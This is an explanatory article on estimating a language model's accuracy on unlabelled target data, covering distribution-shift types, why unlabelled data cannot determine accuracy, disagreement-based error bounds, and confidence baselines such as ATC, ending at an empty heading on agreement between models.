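# Predicting how well a language model performs on new tasks without labels

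## Estimating performance on a task with no answer key

Researchers normally measure a language model's accuracy by comparing its answers with an answer key. Label-free performance estimation means predicting that accuracy when no key exists. One common approach is to train a second, usually much smaller, predictor on cases where the answers have already been marked, then apply it to unmarked ones. The predictor may use the wording of the questions, the probabilities the language model assigned to its own words, or the activations inside the network. It can be wrong if the new cases differ from those it was trained on.

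Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evaluate*, give the typical example of a company that wants to use a new text-to-SQL model, which turns employees' plain-language questions into queries on an internal database. The company has no correct queries to compare with the model's, and domain experts would need weeks to write them. In other organisations, the data change too fast for anyone to label, or privacy rules prevent annotators from seeing them. Other datasets with answer keys usually do exist, along with earlier models' scores on them.

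The text-to-SQL model is the *evaluated model*, whose performance we want to know. The company's unmarked questions are the *target*. The older datasets and the models already scored on them are the *source*, and the predictor trained on the source is the *learned evaluator*. A *feature* is any quantity the evaluator can compute without the answer key, such as the average probability the model gave to its chosen answers. A *label* is the correct answer to a question when we discuss the evaluated model, but when we discuss the evaluator it is the outcome to be predicted, either whether a single answer is right or the accuracy on a whole dataset.

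In symbols, let $M$ be the evaluated model, $T$ the set of target questions, $a(M,T)$ the share of them that $M$ answers correctly, and $\phi(M,T)$ the features. Building an evaluator means choosing a function $g$ so that

$$g(\phi(M,T)) \approx a(M,T).$$

Developers cannot check this on the target, so they choose $g$ on the source, typically by minimising the squared gap between $g(\phi(M_i,S_i))$ and the known accuracy $a(M_i,S_i)$ over many pairs of a model $M_i$ and a labelled dataset $S_i$. Suppose a model's average confidence on three source datasets is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and its accuracy is 85%, 75% and 65%. The function "confidence minus 0.05" fits perfectly. On a target with average confidence 0.6, it gives an estimate of 55%, which is correct only if the model is also overconfident by five points there, and unlabelled data alone cannot show whether it is.

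### Which labels remain

"No labels" almost always refers to the target. How much labelled material remains elsewhere depends on what is new.

*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) formalised the problem of predicting a familiar language model's performance on a new dataset. Its evaluator takes the model, a collection of labelled "seen" datasets (typically at least 100 examples each), a prompt, and the unlabelled test questions. Because the same model has already answered the seen datasets, the evaluator can learn how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy. The experiments covered 91 datasets and OPT and LLaMA models of 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. The prompts also contained a few solved examples from the target task, so the task was not entirely unlabelled.

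When a new model is evaluated on familiar datasets, the answer key exists, so the evaluator could run the model and mark its answers. Predicting the score saves that expense. The evaluator uses earlier models' scores on the same questions, sometimes with a few scores for the new model. The earlier scores are very informative because a dataset that was hard for ten models is probably hard for the eleventh. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) measured this for grammatical parsers, which long predate today's chat models. Guessing the overall mean score gave a typical error of 17.7 points, and guessing the average of the other parsers' scores on the same dataset reduced it to 5.0.

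The company's case has both a new model and a new dataset. Pham and colleagues built MetaEvaluator for this case and first train it on a pool of reference models. The user then runs the new model on labelled source data, measures its accuracy, and uses the results to adjust a short vector that represents the model, leaving the rest of the evaluator fixed. After this step, the evaluator estimates the model's performance on the unlabelled target data. An "unseen" model here means one that was not in the original pool. The user still needs scored answers from that model, and MetaEvaluator does not address the harder problem of evaluating a model when the user cannot obtain them.

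### One number for a dataset, or one for each answer

A company choosing a model needs a *dataset-level estimate*, which is a single figure for the model's accuracy on the whole target dataset. An employee deciding whether to run one generated query needs an *instance-level prediction*, which is the probability that one particular answer is, or will be, correct.

A model's accuracy on a dataset can be estimated by averaging the predicted probabilities that its individual answers are correct. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) get these probabilities from a small classifier that takes as input how uncertain the model was at each step of writing an answer. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability for answer $i$ out of $m$, the estimate is $\hat a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i$. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and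 colleagues (2025) instead flag the answers predicted to be wrong and report the share left unflagged.

Four metrics recur in the literature, and an evaluator can do well on one and badly on another.

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. If the estimates for three datasets are 70%, 60% and 85%, and the true values are 80%, 55% and 85%, the errors are 10, 5 and 0 points, so the MAE is 5 points.

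*Rank correlation* compares only the order of the estimates with the order of the true accuracies. Spearman's coefficient is 1 when the estimates put the datasets in the true order and −1 when they reverse it. Estimates of 60%, 50% and 40% for datasets with true accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have a rank correlation of 1 and an MAE of 30 points. Estimates of 69%, 70% and 71% for true accuracies of 71%, 70% and 69% have a rank correlation of −1 and an MAE of 1.3 points. The second case is plausible, because Rammouz and colleagues found that rankings become more reliable as the true differences between domains grow, as one would expect if small errors can swap datasets with similar accuracies. The order may be enough for somebody deciding where to spend an annotation budget, but somebody who must guarantee 90% accuracy needs estimates that are close to the true values.

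*AUROC* measures how well a score separates individual correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

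*Calibration error* measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The usual method groups answers with similar predictions, measures the gap between the average prediction and the accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps weighted by group size. Suppose an evaluator gives ten answers a probability of 0.8 and six are right, and gives ten others 0.4 and four are right. The gaps are 20 points and 0, so the calibration error is 10 points. The average prediction is 0.6 and the true accuracy is 50%, so the dataset-level estimate is also off by 10 points. If six of the second ten were right instead, both groups would be off by 20 points, in opposite directions. The calibration error would rise to 20 points, but the average prediction of 0.6 would match the accuracy. The error of an averaged estimate can never exceed the calibration error on the same answers, but it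 can be much smaller.

A paper that reports only an evaluator's AUROC gives little evidence of how well the evaluator would estimate a dataset's accuracy. An evaluator that assigns 0.7 to every answer in a dataset where 70% are right has a perfect dataset-level estimate but an AUROC of 0.5. One that gives every correct answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 has a perfect AUROC, but its average score is useless as an estimate of accuracy. Across nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and ten science and mathematics benchmarks, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that AUROC explained less than a tenth of the variation in dataset-level error. They attribute this to predictions that are noisy for single answers but roughly calibrated, so that averaging cancels the noise.

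### How a target can differ from the source

A target is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it differs systematically from the source. Statisticians classify these differences by which part of the joint distribution $p(x,z)$ changes, where $x$ is an answer's features and $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the standard classification.

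Under *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the features change, but the chance of being correct given the features, $p(z \mid x)$, stays the same. A reading-comprehension model might be right on 90% of questions about formal prose and 70% about informal prose. If the source is four-fifths formal, average accuracy is 86%. If the target is nine-tenths informal, accuracy drops to 72%. An evaluator with a feature for formality will predict this drop correctly by reweighting the accuracies measured on the source.

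Real drops of this size are common. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built new test sets for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by following the original procedure with passages from new sources. Across more than 100 models, average F1 (a score for word overlap with the reference answer) fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human scores fell by at most 3 points, so how hard the new questions looked to a person would have been a poor guide to the models' losses.

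Under *label shift*, by contrast, the share of correct answers, $p(z)$, changes, while the distribution of features among correct answers stays the same, as does the distribution among wrong ones. Suppose a model is highly confident on 90% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. On a source where it scores 80%, a highly confident answer is correct 92% of the time and any other answer 36% of the time. The target has the same kinds of questions but more that the model cannot do, and its accuracy there is 50%. The model is now highly confident on 60% of its answers, so an evaluator that reuses the source percentages estimates accuracy as $0.6 \times 0.92 + 0.4 \times 0.36$, or about 70%, which is twenty points too high. A user who knew this was label shift could easily correct the estimate by solving $0.9a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.6$ for the target accuracy $a$, which gives $a =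 0.5$.

The third possibility is a change in the relation between features and correctness itself, which most authors call *concept shift*. For example, after an election replaces a country's prime minister, a model asked who holds the office may give the same answer to the same question with the same confidence as before, but the answer is now wrong. A less clear-cut example comes from probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) reports that probes trained on different source datasets sometimes rank the same target answers in nearly opposite orders. If one of two exactly opposite rankings has an AUROC of 0.7, the other has 0.3, which is worse than chance.

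Quantification is the statistical problem of estimating how common each class is in an unlabelled collection. It applies here because accuracy is the share of answers in the class "correct". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) treats label shift as more manageable than other kinds of dataset shift, which it notes often need extra assumptions or domain knowledge. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how features relate to labels.

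The kind of shift an evaluator faces depends partly on the features it uses. In the example of formal and informal passages, removing the formality feature leaves only confidence. If the model is equally confident on both kinds of passage, the same confidence now goes with a lower chance of being right, so a harmless covariate shift has become a change in the relation between feature and correctness. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that covariate shift dominates in text and image data, while concept shift is widespread in tabular data, probably because tables often lack variables that matter. An evaluator's few summary numbers are more like tabular data than text, because they too can leave out variables that matter.

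Papers name these shifts inconsistently. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a broad taxonomy, uses "label shift" for a change in $p(y \mid x)$, which the other works here call "concept shift".

### From translation scores to language models

Early work predicted performance on language tasks without using the model's answers. Xia and colleagues described each past experiment by features such as the size of the training data, the vocabulary and the distance between the languages involved, and trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the score on nine tasks. For translating TED talks, the predictions were typically off by 6.0 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Ten machine-translation researchers who saw the same past results were typically off by 7.3 points, and guessing the mean was off by 12.6. Xia and colleagues assumed that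 training and test data came from the same distribution, so they included no features for the test set. The method also extrapolated poorly. Its predictions for Portuguese–English systems of various sizes were about 10 points off, because hardly any past experiment had scored as high as those systems did.

Methods for estimating accuracy from unlabelled test data were developed in image recognition. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) treated a whole dataset as one training example and the classifier's accuracy on it as the label. They needed thousands of labelled datasets but had only a handful, so they made more by changing the backgrounds, colours and angles of labelled images. They trained a network on 2,000 such datasets of handwritten digits and used it to estimate a digit classifier's accuracy on other data. The estimate for photographed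 house numbers was 27.5%, against a true accuracy of 25.5%, and the estimate for scanned postal digits was 64.1%, within 0.1 percentage points of the true accuracy.

A simpler evaluator, which used only the statistical distance between the new images and the training set, estimated accuracy at 80% on one collection of object photographs when it was actually 93%. The photographs' plain backgrounds made them unlike the training images but also easy to classify, which shows that greater distance doesn't always mean greater difficulty. The results came from only five real test datasets, so they were promising but preliminary. Deng and Zheng also warned that a target dataset with entirely different classes would still get an estimate, but the estimate would be wrong.

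Several parts of this recipe don't work for language models. *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the image methods compare the target with the model's training data, which is usually unknown for language models, and that others need several trained copies of the model, which is impractical for models this large. Evaluators of language models therefore mostly use labelled benchmarks, on which anyone can run the model, as the source. "Out of distribution" then means outside those benchmarks, not outside the model's training data. Fu and colleagues avoid the phrase for that reason and write of "seen" and "unseen" tasks instead.

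Free text is also harder to score than an image classifier's output, which either matches the label or does not. A correct written answer can take many forms, so a person or a program has to judge it, even on the source. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro had another language model compare final answers with the references, and a manual check of 1,000 cases agreed with its verdicts 99% of the time. *From Signals to Transfer* also used a language model's verdicts, after finding them much closer to human judgement than automatic word matching was. In such cases, the "true" accuracy that an evaluator learns from is itself a measurement and includes any errors the judge makes.

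Hu and colleagues tested a dozen estimation methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fitting them on one dataset and applying them to another. Errors were generally higher than when the methods were fitted and applied on the same dataset, by as much as 740% between a commonsense reading dataset and a summarisation dataset. The error went down between film reviews and Amazon reviews.

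## Why unlabelled data alone cannot settle accuracy

Better estimation methods might reduce some of the errors that Hu and colleagues measured, but no method can guarantee a small error on every target, because two targets can have the same inputs and different correct answers.

Suppose two companies have identical sales databases and their employees ask the same 1,000 questions. Company A counts refunded orders as sales and Company B does not, but neither has written this down. The text-to-SQL model writes the same 1,000 queries for both, each with a confidence of 0.8, and none of the queries subtracts refunds. For Company A, 800 of the queries are correct. Only 500 are correct for Company B, because the other 300 should have subtracted refunds.

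An evaluator can use the questions, the queries, the model's activations and the labelled source data, but all of these are the same for both companies. It therefore gives both the same estimate, $e$. Its error is $|e-80|$ points at Company A and $|e-50|$ at Company B, and for any $e$

$$|e-80|+|e-50|\ \ge\ 30.$$

At least one of the two errors is therefore 15 points or more. An estimate of 65% is off by 15 points at both companies, and no estimate has a smaller worst-case error. The average confidence, 80%, is exactly right for Company A but 30 points too high for Company B. Picking the estimate at random doesn't help, because the two expected errors still add up to at least 30 points.

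Even a million unlabelled questions would not help, and neither would more features, unless one of them revealed the convention. In general, the smallest maximum error anyone can guarantee is half the distance between the lowest and highest accuracy that the evidence allows. If every answer might be right or wrong, accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, so the best guarantee is an error of at most 50 points, which is achieved by always guessing 50%.

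### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a general version of this for classifiers. They assumed complete knowledge, which no real estimator has, of the source distribution $p_s(x,y)$, where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, and of the distribution of target inputs $p_t(x)$. They showed that target accuracy is identifiable, meaning that only one value fits what is known, if and only if these distributions and any assumptions about the shift uniquely determine $p_t(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input.

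If only one candidate for $p_t(y\mid x)$ remains, averaging the classifier's chance of error over the target inputs gives its error rate. For the converse, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two candidates, $p$ and $p'$, that both fit the data but disagree on some inputs that occur in the target. Consider a classifier that predicts 0 wherever $p$ makes class 1 more likely than $p'$ does, and 1 wherever $p$ makes it less likely. On every input where the candidates disagree, this classifier is more likely to be wrong under $p$ than under $p'$. Its accuracy therefore depends on which candidate is true, and the data cannot determine that.

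The result covers methods that must work for any classifier. For one particular classifier, two candidates for $p_t(y\mid x)$ can give the same number of right answers even if they disagree about which ones are right. For example, each could make a different set of 800 queries correct. The proof also shows why Garg and colleagues call estimating accuracy as hard as finding the best possible classifier, because anyone who knew $p_t(y\mid x)$ could choose the most likely label for each input.

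Therefore, no single method works under every kind of shift, even if the only candidates are covariate shift and label shift. Garg and colleagues show this with inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves whose proportions change between source and target. For any classifier, the same data imply one error rate under covariate shift and a different one under label shift. Similarly, the unlabelled answers of the earlier model that was highly confident on 60% of its target answers fit both covariate shift, which would make its accuracy about 70%, and label shift, which would make it 50%.

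### What a fixed relation between features and success buys

Let $x$ again stand for an answer's features and $z$ for whether it is correct. If the chance of success given the features is the same in source and target, the accuracy on the target is

$$a_T=\sum_x p_T(x)\,p_T(z{=}1\mid x)=\sum_x p_T(x)\,p_S(z{=}1\mid x).$$

The left-hand equality always holds. The right-hand one uses the assumption and removes the target labels from the formula. The evaluator can learn $r(x)=p_S(z{=}1\mid x)$ from the source and observe the features in the target, so averaging the learned $r(x)$ over the target inputs, as Memoli Buffa and Del Corro do, gives the right accuracy apart from chance variation. For 1,000 independent answers that each have a 0.8 chance of being right, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points.

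This requires $r$ to be correct for the feature values that are common in the target, which a good average on the source does not ensure. Suppose a predictor is 20 points too high for one kind of answer and correct for the rest. If that kind makes up 1% of the source, the mistake raises the source estimate by only 0.2 points, and a developer would probably never notice it. If it makes up half of the target, the target estimate is 10 points too high.

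The derivation fails when the target contains feature values that never occur in the source, because $p_S(z{=}1\mid x)$ is then undefined. Suppose every source answer is shorter than 500 words and 40% of the target answers are longer. If the model is right on 80% of the short target answers, they contribute 48 percentage points to its accuracy. The long ones could contribute anything from 0 to 40, so the accuracy lies between 48% and 88%. A trained predictor will still output a probability for each long answer, but only by extrapolating. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) attributes the looseness of existing error bounds to this lack of overlap.

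A hidden variable can also break the derivation, as formality did in the earlier example once it was no longer a feature. If $u$ is the hidden variable, then

$$p(z{=}1\mid x)=\sum_u p(u\mid x)\,p(z{=}1\mid x,u),$$

and the left side changes whenever $p(u\mid x)$ does, even if the model's ability on each kind of question stays the same. Suppose that, at a confidence of 0.8, a model is right on 95% of questions whose answers appeared in its training data and on 45% of the others. In an old public benchmark, 70% of the questions might be of the familiar kind, which gives an accuracy of 80%. In a company's private data the share might be 10%, and accuracy drops to 50%. An evaluator that uses only confidence would estimate 80% for both.

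Adding features leaves fewer variables hidden but makes overlap harder to get. Hardly any target question occurs in the source, so using the full text of the question as the feature gives almost no overlap. Using confidence alone usually gives good overlap but leaves everything else hidden. Garg and colleagues show that a compressed set of features is enough if it keeps all the information in the input about the correct label, but nobody can confirm that on an unlabelled target. They tested average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method based on a confidence cut-off, on Living-17, a benchmark of animal photographs. Its estimates were off by 4.2 points on average when the target had the same kinds of animal as the source. With new kinds of animal in the same broad categories, the error rose to 11.4 points, which was still the lowest of any method they compared.

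Under label shift, a different calculation gives the accuracy, but only if right and wrong answers have different features. In the earlier example, the model was highly confident on 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so a 3-point error in measuring the share of confident answers becomes a 5-point error in accuracy. If those figures were 65% and 55%, the same 3-point error would become a 30-point error, and if they were equal, the calculation would be impossible. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the labels and some features to shift together, and proves that accuracy is still identifiable if only a few features shift.

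### Error bounds from disagreement

A user who can't get a trustworthy estimate of accuracy may settle for a lower bound on it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive one for image classifiers. They train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the evaluated classifier on source images and disagree with it on target images as often as possible. The critic's predictions are a pessimistic guess at the true labels that still roughly fits the source data.

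Write $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of the evaluated classifier $h$ on source and target. Let $\Delta(h,h')$ be the rate at which $h$ and a critic $h'$ disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source. If $h'$ were the true labelling, $\Delta$ would be exactly the rise in error from source to target. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the trained critic's $\Delta$ is at least as large as the true labelling's. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

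$$\epsilon_T(h)\ \le\ \hat\epsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where hats mark measured values and $n_S$ and $n_T$ are the numbers of source and target images. Suppose the source error is 10% and the critic disagrees with the classifier on 5% of source images and 25% of target images. The target error is then at most 30% plus the square-root term, which is 4.8 points for 5,000 images of each kind and $\delta=0.01$. Accuracy is therefore at least 65%. Some of the targets in the experiments had as few as 68 images, for which the square-root term alone is more than 18 points.

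Rosenfeld and Garg compared the bound with ATC across 11 image benchmarks. Coverage is the share of targets on which true accuracy was at least as high as predicted.

| Method | MAE (points) | Coverage | Average overestimate, where accuracy was overestimated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| ATC, lowered to aim for 95% coverage | 15.0 | 94.4% | 8.8 |
| Bound, critic uses the classifier's output scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
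| Bound, critic uses the classifier's internal features | 28.1 | 100% | none |

Using the bound to avoid overestimating accuracy more than doubled the average error, and lowering ATC's estimates by a fixed margin increased it just as much. The bound's advantage is that on the rare occasions when it failed, it was only slightly too high, while the lowered ATC estimates were still almost 9 points too high when they failed.

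The assumption about the critic is explicit, but confirming it takes target labels, which the user lacks. Rosenfeld and Garg had those labels and used a test strict enough to leave almost no doubt. They could confirm the assumption for 26% of the larger targets when the critic used output scores and for 56% when it used internal features. They could also predict one kind of failure, which involves training methods that deliberately make source and target images look alike inside the network. This leaves the critic little room to treat the images differently, and coverage for classifiers trained this way was 75%.

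Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, that with more than two classes, a critic can optimise its training objective perfectly and still fall short of the greatest possible disagreement. The bound is then tighter than it should be and may be false. Training with their corrected objective produced the larger disagreement in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. With either objective, though, the bounds failed more often than $\delta$ allows when $\delta$ was set very low.

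Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tightened the bound by training the critic to disagree less on target images that resemble source images. In their experiments, this cut the average error from 15.3 to 11.9 points and lowered coverage from 98.9% to 93.4%. They also give a more general bound with an extra term, $\lambda$, the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier of the permitted type could achieve. If the source followed Company A's convention and the target Company B's, no classifier could fit both and $\lambda$ would be large. Calculating $\lambda$ requires target labels, so Mishra and Liu set it to zero by assuming that one labelling rule holds everywhere. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also notes that $\lambda$ generally cannot be estimated without test labels. The bound therefore depends on a fixed relation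 between inputs and correct answers. Mishra and Liu leave language models to future work because it is unclear what "disagreement" should mean for free text.

### Whether real shifts are regular

One objection to the impossibility argument is that nobody chooses the correct answers to defeat the evaluator. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that if the true labels were the worst possible, classifiers would score exactly 0% on new data, which never happens. That is a good reason not to expect errors of 50 points, but in the example of the two companies, an unwritten convention was enough to cause the problem without an adversary.

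Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, accept that no method works without assumptions, but ask whether real shifts have a simple structure that makes prediction possible. On six of the eight image shifts they highlight, accuracy on the new data was almost a straight-line function of accuracy on the old data across many models, once both were suitably rescaled. Where this held, they could use how often pairs of models agreed to estimate accuracy to within about 2 points. The line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy on tissue images from different hospitals and 74% on wildlife photographs. Agreement between models also stopped following a straight line on these two datasets, so a user could have detected the problem without labels. However, relying on this warning sign is also an assumption, based on patterns seen in past shifts.

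Some of the regularity may come from the choice of benchmarks. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that would lower a model's accuracy if it relied on shortcuts, such as a background that usually accompanies an object. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of standard test sets, sometimes more than half of the examples, on which models with higher source accuracy did worse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy training labels can also reverse the pattern, using a version of a satellite-image dataset that had been among the most regular in Baek and colleagues' tests.

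How well an evaluator works in practice therefore has to be measured, and it depends on which shifts its users meet. Suppose an evaluator's estimates have been within 5 points of the true accuracy on all of 20 past targets. If those targets and the next one are independent draws from the same population, the record is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 14%. If the next target comes from a different population, the record puts no limit on the chance of failure. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that relying on any method's track record means assuming that whatever made it work before will hold again. In their comparison, the estimation methods overestimated accuracy by more as true accuracy fell, so a good record on mild shifts is weak evidence about severe ones.

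## Baselines and the small labelled sample they must beat

An evaluator with an average error of 4 points can still be less accurate than simply guessing the model's average accuracy on other tasks. Fu and colleagues ran OPT-6.7B on the subjects of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. The model averaged 26.7%, barely above the 25% expected from random choices, and its accuracy varied little between subjects. Guessing the average accuracy on the other subjects gave an error of only 3.5 points, while the best trained evaluator had an error of 3.8. LLaMA-13B averaged 45.5% on the same questions, but its accuracy varied more between subjects, and the same guessing method had an error of 9.9 points. An evaluator's error should therefore be compared with the errors of simple methods on the same targets and of estimates made by marking a few target answers by hand.

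### Five simple estimates

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions from a labelled source dataset and gets seven right. Its confidences, from highest to lowest, are 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.87, 0.84, 0.80, 0.66, 0.57 and 0.50, which average 0.80. It then answers ten unlabelled target questions with confidences of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.77, 0.69, 0.64, 0.59, 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50, which average 0.68. (Ten questions are far too few in practice, but they keep the arithmetic short.) The five standard baselines give estimates of the model's accuracy on the target questions that range from 40% to 70%.

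In the table, $a_S$ is the accuracy on the source, $\bar c_S$ and $\bar c_T$ are the average confidences on source and target, and $r$ is the number of source datasets.

| Baseline | Estimated target accuracy | What it needs | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source average | $\frac{1}{r}\sum_i a(M,S_i)$ | Source accuracies | The target is as hard as the average source dataset | 70% |
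| Average confidence | $\bar c_T$ | Target confidences | Over- and underconfidence cancel on the target | 68% |
| Temperature-scaled confidence | $\bar c_T$ after rescaling by $\tau$ | The model's raw scores on both, and source labels | The same $\tau$ corrects source and target | 61% |
| Difference of confidences | $a_S-(\bar c_S-\bar c_T)$ | Confidences on both, and source accuracy | The model is overconfident by the same number of points on both | 58% |
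| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | Share of target answers with confidence above $t$ | Confidences on both, and source accuracy | Confident wrong answers and unconfident right ones are equally common on the target | 40% |

The source average does not depend on the target, so its error is roughly the typical distance between one dataset's accuracy and the mean. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hu and colleagues compared all of these baselines except the difference of confidences. They first took source and target samples from the same dataset, which makes past accuracy a good guide. The source average was off by 3.5 points, less than the other baselines, and the best evaluators trained on a single feature were off by 3.4.

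Average confidence needs no source data. On multiple-choice questions, the confidence is usually the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. Fu and colleagues found errors of 5.1 to 13.4 points with this method on OPT and LLaMA models. For free text, they added up the log-probabilities of the tokens (word pieces) in the answer. These sums aren't on the same scale as accuracy, so they left the baseline out for those tasks. Hu and colleagues included it by rescaling the sums to lie between 0 and 1. The average error was 20 points on seven classification datasets and 50 on three datasets where the model had to write an answer, so the rescaled numbers were only weakly related to the chance of being right.

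Temperature scaling tries to correct overconfidence. A model computes a raw score $z_k$ for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Dividing them by a temperature $\tau$ first gives

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal without changing which option is most probable. In the example, $\tau=1.9$ lowers the average source confidence from 80% to the true accuracy of 70%, and the same $\tau$ lowers the target confidence from 68% to 61%. Fu and colleagues also chose $\tau$ by matching average confidence to accuracy on the source. This cut the error for OPT-6.7B on one collection of multiple-choice datasets from 13.4 to 4.6 points, but raised it for LLaMA-13B on MMLU from 5.1 to 14.1. Hu and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the error on the classification datasets from 20 to 6 points and made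 almost no difference on the other three.

The difference of confidences makes a similar correction by subtraction. The model in the example is overconfident by 10 points on the source, so the method subtracts 10 points from its target confidence. The evaluator "confidence minus 0.05" from the first section works the same way. If a model is already calibrated on the source, the estimate equals the average confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on image classifiers and reported average errors of 12.7 points for the difference of confidences and 12.3 for plain confidence. The errors may be so similar because the classifiers were already close to calibrated on the source.

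### ATC by hand

ATC turns each confidence into a yes-or-no verdict. The user first chooses a threshold $t$ so that the share of source answers above it equals the source accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[c_i>t]=a_S.$$

In the example, seven of the ten source answers are right, so seven must have confidences above the threshold. Any threshold between 0.66 and 0.80 works, such as 0.75. Four of the ten target answers have confidences above 0.75, so the estimated accuracy is 40%.

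The seven source answers that pass need not be the seven that are right. Perhaps six of them are right and one is wrong, and one right answer falls below the threshold. The two mistakes cancel. In general,

$$\text{share above } t = \text{accuracy} + \text{share wrong but above } t - \text{share right but below } t.$$

ATC sets its confidence threshold so that wrong answers above it and right answers below it are equally common on the source, and it assumes that this still holds on the target. Suppose four of ten target answers are above the threshold, so ATC estimates 40% accuracy. If two of those four are wrong and so are the other six, the true accuracy is 20% and the estimate is 20 points too high. If all four are right and so are three of the others, the true accuracy is 70% and the estimate is 30 points too low.

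ATC uses only the order of the scores, so it works with any score that tends to be higher for right answers, including the log-probability of a whole written answer. But its estimates can fall outside plausible limits. A model's confidence in its chosen answer to a yes-or-no question is at least 50%, so average confidence can never give an estimate below that. ATC gives 40% in the example, which would mean the model does worse than a coin toss.

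### What an error is worth in labels

A user who distrusts all of these methods can pick $n$ target answers at random, mark them, and report the share that are right. If the true accuracy is $a$, this share has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. For errors that follow a bell curve, the average absolute error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. At a true accuracy of 70%, that comes to

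$$0.8\times\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{n}}\approx\frac{0.37}{\sqrt n}.$$

Setting this equal to an evaluator's average error $e$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of labels needed to match that error, $n=2a(1-a)/(\pi e^2)$.

| Average error of the evaluator | Equivalent labels at 50% accuracy | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 points | 16 | 13 | 6 |
| 5 points | 64 | 53 | 23 |
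| 3 points | 177 | 149 | 64 |
| 1 point | 1,592 | 1,337 | 573 |

The bell curve is a rough approximation for the smallest samples, but the formula agrees fairly well with experiment. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, 32 random labels gave errors of 5.6 to 6.4 points and 128 gave 2.8. The formula gives 6.5 and 3.2 for an accuracy of 30%. The measured errors are probably lower because some of the test sets had only about 100 questions, so 32 labels covered about a third of the questions.

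Halving an evaluator's error makes it equivalent to four times as many labels. An evaluator with a 10-point error is about as accurate as a sample of 13 labels, and one with a 3-point error is about as accurate as a sample of 150. If a database expert takes twenty minutes to write a correct query, the first evaluator saves the text-to-SQL company a little over four hours of labelling and the second saves 50 hours. Fu and colleagues estimate that their trained evaluator is equivalent to 40 labels per dataset on average. Hu and colleagues found that average confidence had an average error of 29 points, which by the same measure makes it equivalent to one or two labels.

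The conversion favours the evaluator in one respect, because it uses only the average error. An evaluator with an average error of 4 points may be off by 1 point on nine targets and by 31 on the tenth. The sampling error of random labels is much more predictable, and the user can calculate its likely size from the sample. The conversion also leaves out the number of targets, so it understates how much labelling an evaluator can save. A company that wants separate estimates for 50 departments would need 650 labels to match an evaluator with a 10-point error, and would have to label new examples whenever the data changed.

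### Agreement between models

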